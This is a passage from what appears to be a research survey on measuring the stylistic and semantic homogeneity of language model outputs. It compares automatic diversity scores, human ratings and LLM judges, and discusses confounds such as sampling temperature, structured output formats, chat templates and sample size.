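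That conclusion holds for the five families tested, which may not represent models in general. Five models make only ten pairs. If four models always ended with an offer of help and the fifth never did, four of the ten pairs would disagree. A new habit in a single family could therefore produce a rise as large as the one for closing formulas. Qiu and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling prompts, not models, so the intervals do not show how much the result depends on the choice of families. Patel and colleagues did vary the models, which makes their result more general, though their measure is narrower.

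The models also changed in other ways between releases. The Gemma model grew from 9 to 12 billion parameters, and the Qwen model shrank from 14 to 9 billion. The 2026 OLMo release had a new architecture and only a DPO checkpoint, whereas the earlier ones were trained further. Qiu and colleagues therefore call their trends descriptive. Nearly all the models in their study are small and open because collecting at least 30 answers to every prompt from large commercial models would have been expensive, and they warn that the larger systems may behave differently.

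Both studies used English prompts. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) compared how models interpret proverbs when prompted in one language or across languages, and found embedding similarities between models of 0.78 to 0.88 in both conditions. This suggests that similarity of meaning is not confined to English prompts, but without a baseline it is unclear how unusual these figures are. They also do not show whether openings, layout and vocabulary differ between models in other languages as they do in English.

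### Choices without style

Two studies measure content in a way that style cannot affect, and both include large commercial models. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), Nakayashiki and Watanabe asked 18 models to rank the sentences of web documents by importance. They measured the overlap between the top fifths of the rankings and subtracted the overlap expected from the sentences' position and length. The excess overlap averaged 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026, while it was 0.040 between two human readers who had highlighted the same documents for their own purposes.

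Nakayashiki and Watanabe cannot attribute the increase in agreement between models to release date, because the newer models in their sample were also larger and more often closed. Among several OpenAI models released over a few months, agreement with an earlier GPT model did not rise steadily. The gap between models and readers is partly a product of the method, because models had an instruction and a full ranking, while readers had neither. When they sampled from the models' choices at random, as they had to do with the readers' highlights, agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122.

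In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. Parikh scored each model by how improbable its answers were among those of all the other models. The score is in bits, and each additional bit means that an answer is half as likely. By this score, GPT models became more conventional between GPT-3.5 (2.06 bits) and GPT-6.1 Sol (1.24), as did the Gemini, Grok and Qwen models. Claude fell from 2.29 bits to 1.00 with Opus 4.5, but several fifth-generation Claude models scored higher again, one of them reaching 1.98.

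Across six major providers, later releases gave more conventional answers (correlation −0.27). When Parikh compared small models only with each other, and flagships likewise, the correlation shrank to −0.12 and was no longer significant. Some companies' models seem to be converging on the same answers, but this doesn't seem to be a general trend. The score also partly reflects repetition within models, because a model that varies its answers more will give unusual ones more often.

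## Agreement among the measures and with human readers

Studies of change over time found that models grew more alike by some measures and less alike by others. Such a conflict can mean that one measure is faulty or that the measures capture different properties of the text. Comparing the scores with one another and with readers' judgments helps tell these cases apart.

### How far automatic scores agree

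*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared nine scores on news summaries by six models and on three kinds of human text: whole articles, their first three sentences, and reference summaries. The compression ratio correlated only weakly with Self-BLEU, but highly or moderately with the other scores that count repeated words, including some that take far longer to compute. Self-repetition correlated moderately with the rest. The paper therefore recommends reporting the compression ratio, Self-BLEU, and self-repetition.

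In the published figures for the CNN/Daily Mail articles, the compression ratio and the n-gram diversity score rank the nine sources of text in the same order, except that the two most repetitive sources change places. Ranking the sources by average length gives nearly the same order. The rank correlation between length and compression ratio is 0.92, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Compression ratio and n-gram diversity may therefore agree largely because both respond to length.

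Nine sources are also very few for estimating a correlation. The rank correlation between the compression ratio and self-repetition is about 0.7 on the CNN/Daily Mail texts and 0.4 on the BBC ones, so neither figure can be taken as a fixed property of the two scores.

A weak correlation is even harder to interpret, because it can arise whether a score contains new information or hardly any. A score based on BERTScore, which compares texts through embeddings of their words, also correlated weakly with the compression ratio. It ranged only from 0.667 to 0.702 across the nine sources and did not separate people from models, so Shaib and colleagues consider it of limited use. They recommend Self-BLEU partly because of its weak correlations, but it was 0.003 or lower for seven of the nine sources and so had little variation that could correlate with other scores. In Self-BLEU's favour, the same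 two models, Mistral and StableBeluga, had unusually high scores on both collections of news. The difference disappeared when the researchers cut all the texts to equal length, so it probably came from wording later in the summaries.

The measures can agree completely when the texts are about the same length. Shaib and colleagues also scored essays that people had written alone, with GPT-3, or with a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The essays in each group averaged between 370 and 375 words. On all five scores, including the one based on BERTScore, the essays written alone were the most varied and those written with the instruction-trained model were the least.

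Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity correlates fairly well with overlap in wording but has little relation to the use of lists or headers. When they used two other embedding models, the correlations with wording fell from about 0.64 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and those with list use fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. Embedding similarity also had a rank correlation of 0.65 with sentence-by-sentence matching, partly because both scores used the same embedding model.

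### Early tests against human judgment

None of these correlations shows which score is right. Tevet and Berant addressed that problem before chatbots were widely used, by testing scores on sets of sentences whose diversity they could control. They reasoned that a good score should rise and fall with the diversity they set.

In the first test, language models wrote sets of responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2, and crowdworkers rated the variety of each set from 1 to 5. Distinct-n had a higher rank correlation with temperature than the crowdworkers' ratings did on all three tasks: 0.76 versus 0.69 for story endings, 0.89 versus 0.81 for replies to online comments, and 0.91 versus 0.79 for completions of a three-word prompt.

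The second test controlled content. Crowdworkers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible, then chose one of them and rephrased it five times. A score had to tell the varied sets from the rephrased ones. These are the correlations with the kind of set:

| Method | Story endings | Replies | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT, an embedding model | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
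| People, asked about diversity | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| People, asked about content | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| People, asked about form | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

People did better than every automatic score, although the best embedding nearly matched them on replies. Tevet and Berant then built a harder collection in which distinct-n was unrelated to content. On its replies, people reached 0.7 and the best embedding 0.6. Embedding models have changed a lot since then, so the size of this gap is mainly of historical interest.

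The last two rows led Tevet and Berant to doubt that people can judge separate aspects of diversity well. Asking about content gave nearly the same result as asking about diversity in general. If the wording had varied equally in both kinds of set, the form ratings should have shown a correlation near zero, but distinct-n shows that the variation was not quite equal. For replies, though, the form ratings correlated with content much more strongly than distinct-n did (0.56 against 0.34), which suggests that differences in content influenced how people rated form.

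### How people rated 90 pairs of answers

Qiu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on chatbot answers, which are longer and have formatting. They took 90 pairs of answers to the same question from Infinity-Chat, covering most of the range of embedding similarity. Few pairs differed in headers, bullet points, or opening and closing formulas, so the researchers edited some answers to add such differences without changing the content.

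Eight people took part, with three rating each pair of answers. In the first round, they gave each pair a single score for overall similarity, from 1 (as different as the question allowed) to 5 (nearly identical). A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form. They had not seen the second-round instructions when they gave their first ratings.

Ratings of overall similarity depended mostly on meaning. The partial correlation between overall similarity and meaning, which removes what each has in common with form, was 0.714. The partial correlation between overall similarity and form, controlling for meaning, was 0.326, so the way answers were written also affected how similar they seemed. The first-round instructions mentioned presentation, wording and tone as possible influences on a reader's impression, which may have led people to give form more weight.

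Three extra pairs tested the effect of form more directly. The two texts in each pair had rather different content but used headers, bullets, emphasis, openings and closings in the same way. The eight raters gave these pairs an average of 3.9 for form, 2.1 for meaning and 2.4 overall. Ordinary pairs with comparably low embedding similarity averaged 2.7 for form, 2.6 for meaning and 2.1 overall. Matching form seems to have raised the overall ratings without raising those for meaning, though three pairs are only suggestive. The ratings are also some evidence that people can judge form and meaning separately when asked to.

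This selection shows how the automatic measures correlated with the ratings:

| Similarity in | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.593 | 0.606 | 0.263 |
| Wording (BLEU) | 0.608 | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.140 |
| Mix of punctuation marks | 0.547 | 0.485 | 0.309 |
| Mix of word classes | 0.349 | 0.291 | 0.274 |
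| Use of lists | 0.205 | 0.161 | 0.590 |
| Length | 0.196 | 0.217 | 0.412 |
| Use of headers | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.389 |
| Vocabulary richness (MTLD) | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.064 |
| Opening formula | 0.069 | 0.031 | −0.007 |
| Closing formula | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| Style embedding (StyleDistance) | 0.554 | 0.415 | 0.509 |

The whole-answer embedding, the usual tool in homogeneity research, is a mediocre measure even of meaning. Matching answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model did better, and so did simple overlap in wording. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 90 pairs. The 95% interval for the correlation with meaning is 0.22 to 0.59 for the whole-answer embedding and 0.46 to 0.72 for sentence matching, so sentence matching is probably better, but this is not established. The interval for the whole-answer embedding's correlation with form is −0.07 to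 0.34, so there may be no relationship.

The figure for lists might be lower in ordinary use, because a feature can correlate with ratings only if the pairs differ in it, and the researchers edited some pairs to make them differ.

### The limit set by disagreement between raters

Raters do not fully agree with one another, so no automatic measure can match all of them. Qiu and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement to expect by chance:

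alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Agreement between raters was 0.606 for form, 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for meaning. Raters seem to have had fairly stable but different views about which differences in meaning matter, so the low figure for meaning was probably not due to carelessness. When they saw three of their pairs again with the two answers swapped, they gave the same rating for meaning 19 times out of 24 and never moved by more than one point.

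A rough calculation shows how high a measure could score. If two raters correlate at r on average, and k raters contribute to each average rating, then

expected correlation of one more rater with the average = r × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

ceiling for a perfect measure = √(k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r))

With three raters per pair, the published correlations give these estimates:

| | Overall | Meaning | Form |
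|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Estimate for a fourth rater | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Best automatic measure | 0.61 (BLEU) | 0.61 (sentence matching) | 0.59 (lists) |
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The formulas assume that raters are interchangeable and were designed for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations, so the second decimal place means little. The embedding still falls well short of the ceilings, and disagreement between raters cannot explain the gap. For meaning and overall similarity, the best measures predict the average rating about as well as another person would. This slightly overstates their accuracy, because they are the best of about two dozen measures tested on the same 90 pairs.

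The best single measure of form agrees with human readers clearly less well than another person does. A score that combined lists, headers, length and paragraphs would probably come closer, but Qiu and colleagues kept their features separate.

### Style that raters overlook

The form ratings mainly followed layout. Openings and closings had almost no effect, even though the researchers had edited pairs to vary them. A likely reason is that a list changes the look of a whole answer, while an opening like "Great question!" adds only two words. Recording openings and closings as yes or no doesn't explain the difference, because the program records lists and headers the same way.

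Openings, closings and vocabulary richness are also the features in which models moved furthest apart between 2024 and 2026, so a reader who compares two answers may not notice much of that change. Content embeddings would not reveal it either, since their correlation with similarity in openings was −0.04. Human ratings and embeddings alone are therefore not enough to establish that models write in the same style.

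The style embedding correlated better with form, at 0.509, but it also correlated with meaning at 0.415, almost exactly as strongly as the content embedding did. Answers that share content often share wording and layout too, and style embeddings retain some content. A high score from StyleDistance therefore does not by itself show that two answers are alike in style alone.

Sometimes a style embedding finds a resemblance that people do not perceive. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, some without help and others by editing a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini until it sounded like them. Editing moved the drafts towards each writer's own style according to LUAR, an embedding trained to recognize authors. But the edited texts were still much closer to machine-written text than to the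 writer's unassisted text, and more alike across writers than unassisted texts were. The writers considered the edited texts as representative of their style as what they had written alone.

Part of that gap may come from the embedding, because LUAR is strongly affected by content and each writer's edited and unassisted texts were for different tasks. The writers were also judging whether a text felt like their own, not comparing it with others. Someone can recognize a wedding speech as their own without knowing that dozens of others have the same rhythm.

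### Pairs and whole sets

Homogeneity is a property of a set, but Qiu and colleagues asked readers about pairs, and judgments of the two may differ. A reader may not mind two answers that both end with an offer of help, but will probably find ten such endings irritating.

In the only direct comparison here, which was small, Tevet and Berant asked some crowdworkers to rate the diversity of a whole set of replies and others to rate the similarity of every pair in it. The whole-set ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with temperature, while the averaged pair ratings reached 0.74 and cost three times as much. Averaging over pairs can also hide duplicates, as mean pairwise cosine does.

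People found it hard to judge more than ten responses at once, which limits the size of the sets they can rate as a whole. Tevet and Berant also learned to have each worker write a response first, to show they had read the prompt, and to ask about quality separately, because workers otherwise marked down varied sets for bad writing.

Both studies showed raters only responses to the same prompt, so the near-zero correlations for openings and closings are weak evidence about whether regular users of a chatbot notice its habits. The most useful sets for judging style would contain one model's answers to different prompts, because a shared opening or rhythm could not then come from the subject.

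### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models judge diversity. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, used GPT-4o to compare sets of four sentences that had to include the same few words, such as "dog", "park" and "walk". When they asked it which of two sets was more diverse, GPT-4o chose the second 87% of the time, even though they had shuffled the order. They therefore had it score each set from 1 to 5, gave it examples that people had rated, and averaged five runs.

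With this procedure, GPT-4o agreed with five trained annotators on an average of 80.6% of choices over 70 pairs of sets, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The annotators' agreement with each other had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45. If they chose the first and second sets about equally often, two annotators agreed about 72% of the time on average, so GPT-4o agreed with a typical annotator at least as often as another annotator did.

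Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-4o as the standard for judging other measures. On well-formed sets, an embedding-based Vendi Score agreed with GPT-4o more often than Self-BLEU did, by about 4 to 10 percentage points depending on which model had written the sentences. But the top rating on GPT-4o's scale was for sentences that explore many aspects of a theme, which is diversity of content. The result therefore shows that embeddings are better at measuring content, but not that Self-BLEU is bad at measuring wording.

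A judge can correctly identify the more diverse of two systems yet be unreliable on individual prompts. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compared a model trained for diversity with a baseline on 18 prompts. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the judge's preference for the new model averaged 0.67 and people's averaged 0.66. The paper describes the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the 18 printed pairs have a correlation of only 0.41, and with so few prompts the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. This judge would be adequate for comparing the two systems overall but a poor choice for finding the prompts on which a model repeats itself.

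Researchers can also have the judge label texts one at a time and then calculate the diversity of the labels. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* does this for genre, tone and style. On 100 stories, with quality ratings included, the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. People agreed less about genre, tone and style than about quality. On these labels, the judge was slightly closer to the human consensus than individuals were to one another, but that comparison favours the judge because a consensus is less affected by individual quirks. With labelling, the judge doesn't have to choose between two sets, but the result can only reflect the kinds of style that the labels distinguish.

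The largest test of style similarity measures uses the known origins of texts instead of human opinions. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, gave each method a reference text and two candidates, and had it choose the candidate closer in style. In the first setting, the correct candidate was by the same author as the reference, and the other was a different kind of writing by a different author, such as emails instead of lyrics. In the second, both candidates were the same kind of writing. In the third, a language model wrote both candidates, but had a sample of the author's writing to imitate for only one.

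| Method | Different kinds of writing | Same kind of writing | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.961 | 0.807 | 0.678 |
| BLEU | 0.869 | 0.700 | 0.631 |
| StyleDistance | 0.926 | 0.665 | 0.575 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.157 | 0.263 | 0.418 |

GPT-4.1 was the best single method in the first two settings. In the third, which is closest to homogeneity research, its lead over BLEU was within the margin of error. The right answer is also less certain in that setting, because the imitation may not have captured the author's style. Llama 3.1 8B did far worse than guessing, which suggests a systematic fault, and a researcher who used it without checking would often get the comparison backwards. Jangra and colleagues got the most accurate results by combining several kinds of method.

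These judges date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much better at recognizing who wrote a text, but they won't necessarily agree with ordinary readers. A judge that detects the spaces around a dash may rate two texts as different when most people would see no difference. Such a judge could be too sensitive for research on what readers perceive, but useful for tracking how a model's writing changes.

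### Faulty measures and different targets

A measure is faulty if it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. GPT-4o's preference for the second set was a fault, because the order of the sets has nothing to do with their diversity. The score based on BERTScore had a milder fault on the news summaries, where it hardly varied. Distinct-n's poor results on Tevet and Berant's content test were not a fault, because distinct-n measures wording, and the rephrased sets did vary in wording. Because wording and content can vary separately, counts of words and counts of ideas can rank SET P and SET T in opposite orders, and EAD and embedding diversity can move in opposite directions during training, without any of these measures being faulty.

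Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, applied seven embeddings and four word-based measures to the same texts. In one experiment, 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words, half of them with an AI assistant. The assistant's first full drafts were much more alike than the final stories by both kinds of measure. After people edited the drafts, the word-based measures showed virtually no difference in similarity between stories written with and without AI, but the stories written with AI were still more alike by the embeddings.

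The conflict plausibly arose because people changed the wording more thoroughly than the plot. Length cannot explain it, since all the stories had to fall within the same narrow range. Jo and Raghavan think that both narrative structure and deeper style stayed similar. Their embeddings cannot show whether style did, because none of them fully separates style from content.

Jo and Raghavan treat all 11 measures as imperfect indicators of a single underlying quality, diversity, and look for the overall pattern. This protects against relying on one lucky result, but it works less well when different types of measure disagree, as they did here. Averaging the measures would suggest a weak general loss of diversity, whereas the separate results indicate that diversity of wording recovered and some other kind of diversity did not.

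Controlled sets can separate the two explanations for a conflict, but Tevet and Berant built them only for content. A matching test for style would keep the content fixed and ask people to rate sets whose style varies a lot or very little. This test should be easier to build because, as Tevet and Berant observed, writers can readily rephrase one idea in many ways but can hardly change the ideas without changing the words. StyleDistance's training examples are already pairs with the same meaning but different styles. None of the studies described here has had people rate whole sets of that kind, so there is still no human standard for checking measures of stylistic diversity.

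## Quality, sampling settings and output format as sources of error

A diversity score can also change when the property of interest stays the same. Causes include text length, answer quality, sampling settings, format, the wording of the request, and the number of answers and prompts.

### Incoherent text is varied text

A list of random words can get a perfect distinct-n score, and weak models get a smaller boost because their errors tend to differ from one answer to the next.

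Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, dealt with this by counting only valid outputs. They turned 108 competitive programming problems into open-ended tasks that described the input but let the model decide what to do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a value on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched.

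effective semantic diversity = number of different valid programs ÷ number of all programs

Suppose one model writes 10 valid programs, 9 of them different, and another writes 30 valid programs, 15 of them different. The first scores 9/32 = 0.28 and the second 15/32 = 0.47, even though the second repeats itself far more among its valid programs.

Real models showed a similar pattern. Shypula and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuned models with versions that were also preference-tuned with DPO or reinforcement learning. The table gives the difference between them in units of standard deviation (Cohen's d), with positive values where the preference-tuned models scored higher.

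| Measure | Code, all programs | Code, valid programs only | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | – | +2.36 |
| Semantic diversity, counting quality | +0.77 | −1.31 | +1.54 |
| Semantic diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −1.39 | −2.39 |
| Syntactic diversity | −1.30 | −0.32 (not significant) | – |
| Lexical diversity | −0.83 | −0.05 (not significant) | +1.48 |

In code, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more among valid programs, but they produced enough additional valid programs to outweigh the repetition. Most of the loss of lexical and syntactic diversity disappeared when only valid programs were compared, so failed programs probably supplied much of the other models' apparent variety. In the abstract of a workshop version, Shypula and colleagues described the loss of lexical and syntactic diversity without limiting it to code, but lexical diversity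 rose in creative writing.

### Whether a quality threshold suits a study of style

For code, the validity test hardly depends on style, since a program runs equally well with long or short variable names. Stories have no such test, so Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate them. Their rubric for creative writing covers vocabulary, grammar, punctuation, paragraphing, formatting and the avoidance of clichés. If researchers filtered texts by these ratings before measuring style, they would be selecting on the property they wanted to measure. The filter might discard a story because it was written in sentence fragments, and the remaining stories would look more uniform.

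For stories, the ratings also enter the score directly:

score for a pair = quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

If two stories have a similarity of 0.6 and a quality of 0.5 each, the pair scores 0.10. If both qualities rise to 0.9, the score more than triples to 0.32, even though the stories are just as similar as before. Even without this problem, the result for creative writing would not be evidence about style, because the similarity in this formula concerns themes, ideas and emotional content.

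A filter for research on style should check little more than whether an answer is readable, complete and on topic. Qiu and colleagues came close to this by removing refusals, unfinished answers and leaked reasoning. Researchers should also report how many answers each model lost and the scores before filtering, because users receive the bad answers too. For tasks with a known solution, they can score correct answers separately from incorrect ones, as Karouzos and colleagues do.

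### Temperature and top-p

In Hydari and Iqbal's four-token example, the model's scores for the tokens stay fixed, but the chance that two draws pick different tokens rises from 24% at a temperature of 0.5 to 53% at 1 and 68% at 2. Adding top-p at 0.9 to a temperature of 1 lowers the chance to just over 51%. Two studies using different settings could therefore report very different diversity for the same model. No simple correction would make their figures comparable, because the effect of the settings depends on how the model spreads its probability at every step.

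Models need to be compared at the same settings, but a difference found at one temperature may not hold at others, so testing several makes the comparison more robust. When Shypula and colleagues varied the temperature for three Llama 3.1 models, the base model looked the most diverse by embeddings, although very few of its programs were valid. Effective semantic diversity was lower at both very low and very high temperatures.

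The settings a researcher requests may also differ from those the provider applies. Parikh notes in *The One-Word Census* that providers differ in how they treat the requested temperature. In a study of metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues set both temperature and top-p for nine models but only temperature for the six Claude models, because Anthropic advises against setting both. The Claude models could therefore still sample unlikely tokens that top-p excluded for the others, which may have slightly raised their measured diversity.

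Parikh also repeated the census with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Phi-4, the model with the most unusual answers, lost 2 of its 5.30 bits, and most of the other unconventional models also moved towards the common answers. Much of their originality came from sampling less probable tokens, so users would see less of it at a low temperature.

### Asking for structured data

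Software usually asks a model to answer in a machine-readable format such as JSON. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) tested whether the format changes the answer. He used an earlier version of the census, with 31 prompts and four runs per model, and replaced "Reply with one word only" with a request for a particular format. The second column covers models that followed the format at least 90% of the time. The third shows how often the models answered "serendipity" when asked to pick any word.

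| Requested format | Change in average surprisal (bits) | "Serendipity" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain word | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 (not significant) | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 (not significant) | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

JSON mostly strengthened existing preferences, and the most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. But some models switched to answers they never gave in plain replies. Asked for a color, Claude Fable 5 never said "cerulean" in 20 plain replies and always said it in 20 JSON replies. Most of the effect came from asking for JSON. On the 36 models that supported forcing the output to fit the format, the request alone lowered the average from 1.79 to 1.56 bits, and forcing the format lowered it only to 1.53.

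A provider might lower the temperature when it detects a request for JSON. To check, Parikh divided the number of different answers each model gave by its number of runs. This ratio fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39, so a hidden temperature change is an unlikely explanation.

The study also found two misleading increases in diversity scores. The Granite model produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time, and its malformed replies initially raised its score by 1.49 bits. Llama 4 Maverick followed the JSON format perfectly and changed its answers less than most models, but its score rose by 0.56 bits. Surprisal depends on what the other models answer, so Maverick's answers became more unusual largely because the other models moved towards the common answers.

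Parikh tried only one wording per format, so part of each effect may come from that wording. One-word answers also reflect content rather than style. With longer answers, a request for JSON would probably suppress headings, greetings and closing offers of help. Researchers who collect answers in JSON for convenience could then miss the habits in which models differ most.

### Chat templates

A chat template is the hidden text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same instructions with and without their templates, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. Diversity was higher without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. For Llama 3 8B, the average embedding distance between continuations of the same short story was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.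 On a news-writing task, distinct-n and Self-BLEU also showed more diversity without the template for all five models, and the articles varied more in length.

Lower quality could explain some of this gain, because a chat model without its template may not recognize the text as a request. An experiment by Yun and colleagues helps check this explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on instructions in the usual template and tested it with and without the template, then trained another copy on the same material without a template. The first four rows give embedding distances, and the last gives the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

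| Task | Trained and tested with template | Trained with, tested without | Trained and tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations (ELI5) | 0.462 | 0.524 | 0.585 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.425 | 0.551 | 0.526 |
| Short stories (ROCStories) | 0.365 | 0.474 | 0.398 |
| Short stories (Story Cloze) | 0.377 | 0.456 | 0.391 |
| Following instructions | 0.309 | 0.165 | 0.314 |

Removing the template from a model trained with it nearly halved its score for following instructions. A copy trained without a template did not have this problem. On explanations and longer stories, the copy was also much more diverse than the model with the template, so the template itself seems to make those answers less diverse. On the two short-story tasks, the copy showed little of the diversity that the first model gained when its template was removed. Much of that gain therefore probably came from testing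 the first model in a format it had not been trained for. Yun and colleagues' conclusion that the copy is as diverse as the first model without its template is too general, because it does not hold for the short-story tasks.

Yun and colleagues also found that raising the temperature increased diversity less when the template was present, so the measured effect of temperature can depend on the format. Format also complicates comparisons of base and chat models, because researchers normally prompt a base model without a template. Running the chat model with and without the template would show how much of the difference depends on format.

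### The wording of the request

Researchers can also change a score by asking the model for variety, though not always in the intended direction. When Yun and colleagues told a small Llama model to be creative, its travel recommendations became more varied (entropy rose from 2.10 to 3.51), but its book recommendations became much less varied (entropy fell from 2.15 to 0.95). The variety of its stories hardly changed.

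Of the five alternative wordings that Schaeffer and colleagues tried in their study of metaphors, the poet persona had the largest effect. It raised the pooled effective rank from 43.7 to 120.2 and the average within a model from 17.4 to 28.9. The rise in pooled Rao's Q was about two thirds as large as the gap between the least and most varied topics under the plain prompt. The poet persona's answers were about a quarter shorter, so length doesn't explain the increase. A smaller change, asking for a metaphor "involving" time instead of "about" time, made little difference on most measures.

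The number of ideas did not rise significantly under the persona, but the count could hardly have detected many new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 100 answers per topic and kept an idea only if at least ten answers shared it, so no topic could have more than ten ideas. Answers with rarer ideas went into an unclassified remainder, which roughly doubled under the persona. The persona also reduced the most common idea's share of the classified answers from 48% to 34%.

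A study using the poet prompt would find a different level of homogeneity in the same 15 models than one using the plain prompt, whether the persona added ideas or only varied the wording.

### How many answers

Some scores change with the number of answers sampled. Suppose a model has ten ideas and uses them equally often. Ten answers will contain 6.5 different ideas on average, or 0.65 per answer. Fifty answers will contain nearly all ten ideas, or about 0.2 per answer. The share of pairs of answers with different ideas is 90% on average in both cases.

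Shypula and colleagues prove that if a model can express only a limited number of meanings, the number of different meanings divided by the number of answers approaches zero as answers accumulate. The share of pairs that differ in meaning approaches a constant, the Simpson index of the meanings. They therefore used the share of differing pairs when they compared only valid programs. A quality filter may leave 10 answers from one model and 50 from another, and dividing meanings by answers would then favour the model with more failures.

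Averages over pairs look more precise than they are. Fifty answers make 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs, but only 50 of the draws are independent. Each answer belongs to 49 pairs, so one unusual answer affects 49 similarities.

Suppose that a model compares time to a river 80% of the time and to a thief 20% of the time. In the long run, 68% of pairs will share an image. A sample of 50 should contain about 40 rivers, but 37 or 43 would be quite ordinary:

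| Rivers in 50 answers | Pairs with the same image | Share of 1,225 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 744 | 61% |
| 40 | 825 | 67% |
| 43 | 924 | 75% |

The standard error of the share is 6.8 percentage points, about five times the 1.3 points it would be if the 1,225 pairs were independent. A researcher who used the smaller figure could easily mistake chance variation for a real difference between two models.

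### How many prompts

Studies usually want to generalize beyond the prompts they happened to use, and prompts differ a great deal in how similar their answers are. The prompt is then the natural unit for estimating error. A bootstrap does this in four steps:

1. Calculate the diversity score for each prompt separately.
2. Draw prompts at random from the original list, with replacement, until the new list is as long as the old one.
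3. Average the scores of the drawn prompts, counting a prompt twice if it was drawn twice.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

To compare two models, the researcher uses the same sample of prompts for both and records the difference, so that an unusually easy or difficult prompt affects both models. Parikh resampled the census categories 2,000 times in this way and reported 90% intervals.

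Resampling individual answers is riskier. Drawing 50 answers with replacement from a set of 50 gives about 32 different ones on average, and the rest are exact copies. The copies make the set look more homogeneous, particularly on counts of different answers and on the Vendi Score.

More prompts usually help more than more answers per prompt. For example, suppose that true scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that 50 answers estimate each one with a standard error of 0.07. With P prompts,

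standard error of the average = √((0.15² + 0.07²) ÷ P)

For 100 prompts, this is 0.017. Doubling the answers to 100 per prompt would reduce it only to 0.016, while doubling the prompts to 200 would reduce it to 0.012 with the same total number of answers.

Claims about language models in general also depend on which models a study includes. In the study of structured output, Parikh tested the effect of JSON across the 31 categories and again across the 44 models, and it was significant both times. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated some intervals across topics and others by leaving out one model at a time. Their rewording experiment produced 108 combinations of topic, measure and level of pooling for each wording, but they ran their significance tests across topics because all the combinations reused the same 12 topics. The one-sided sign test they used cannot give a p-value below 1 in 4,096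 with 12 topics, however many answers each model writes.

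## Detecting diversity collapse across training checkpoints

Developers who save checkpoints can sample answers from each one and look for diversity collapse, a large fall in the variety of a model's outputs during training. All the checkpoints have to answer the same prompts at the same sampling settings, and the measure has to be sensitive to the kind of diversity that is disappearing. Diversity is hardest to measure at the starting point, the base model, because it does not reliably answer requests and the method researchers use to get answers from it affects how varied those answers are.

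### Getting answers from a base model

Fortier and colleagues prompted the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B for metaphors in three ways. The plainest prompt was an unfinished sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The second listed three well-known metaphors first. The third began with "Sure! Happy to help." to look like a chatbot's reply, and it produced the most uniform answers from all three models. With this prompt, 87% of Llama's answers compared time to a river, while 85% of Olmo's and 76% of Qwen's compared it to a thief. With the plainest prompt, the images for time ranged from a rubber band to a worm.

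The choice of example metaphors also made a large difference to the answers about time:

| Examples in the prompt | River | Thief | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three well-known metaphors | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| One well known, one less usual, one odd | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Three sensible but less usual metaphors | 27% | 2% | 71% |

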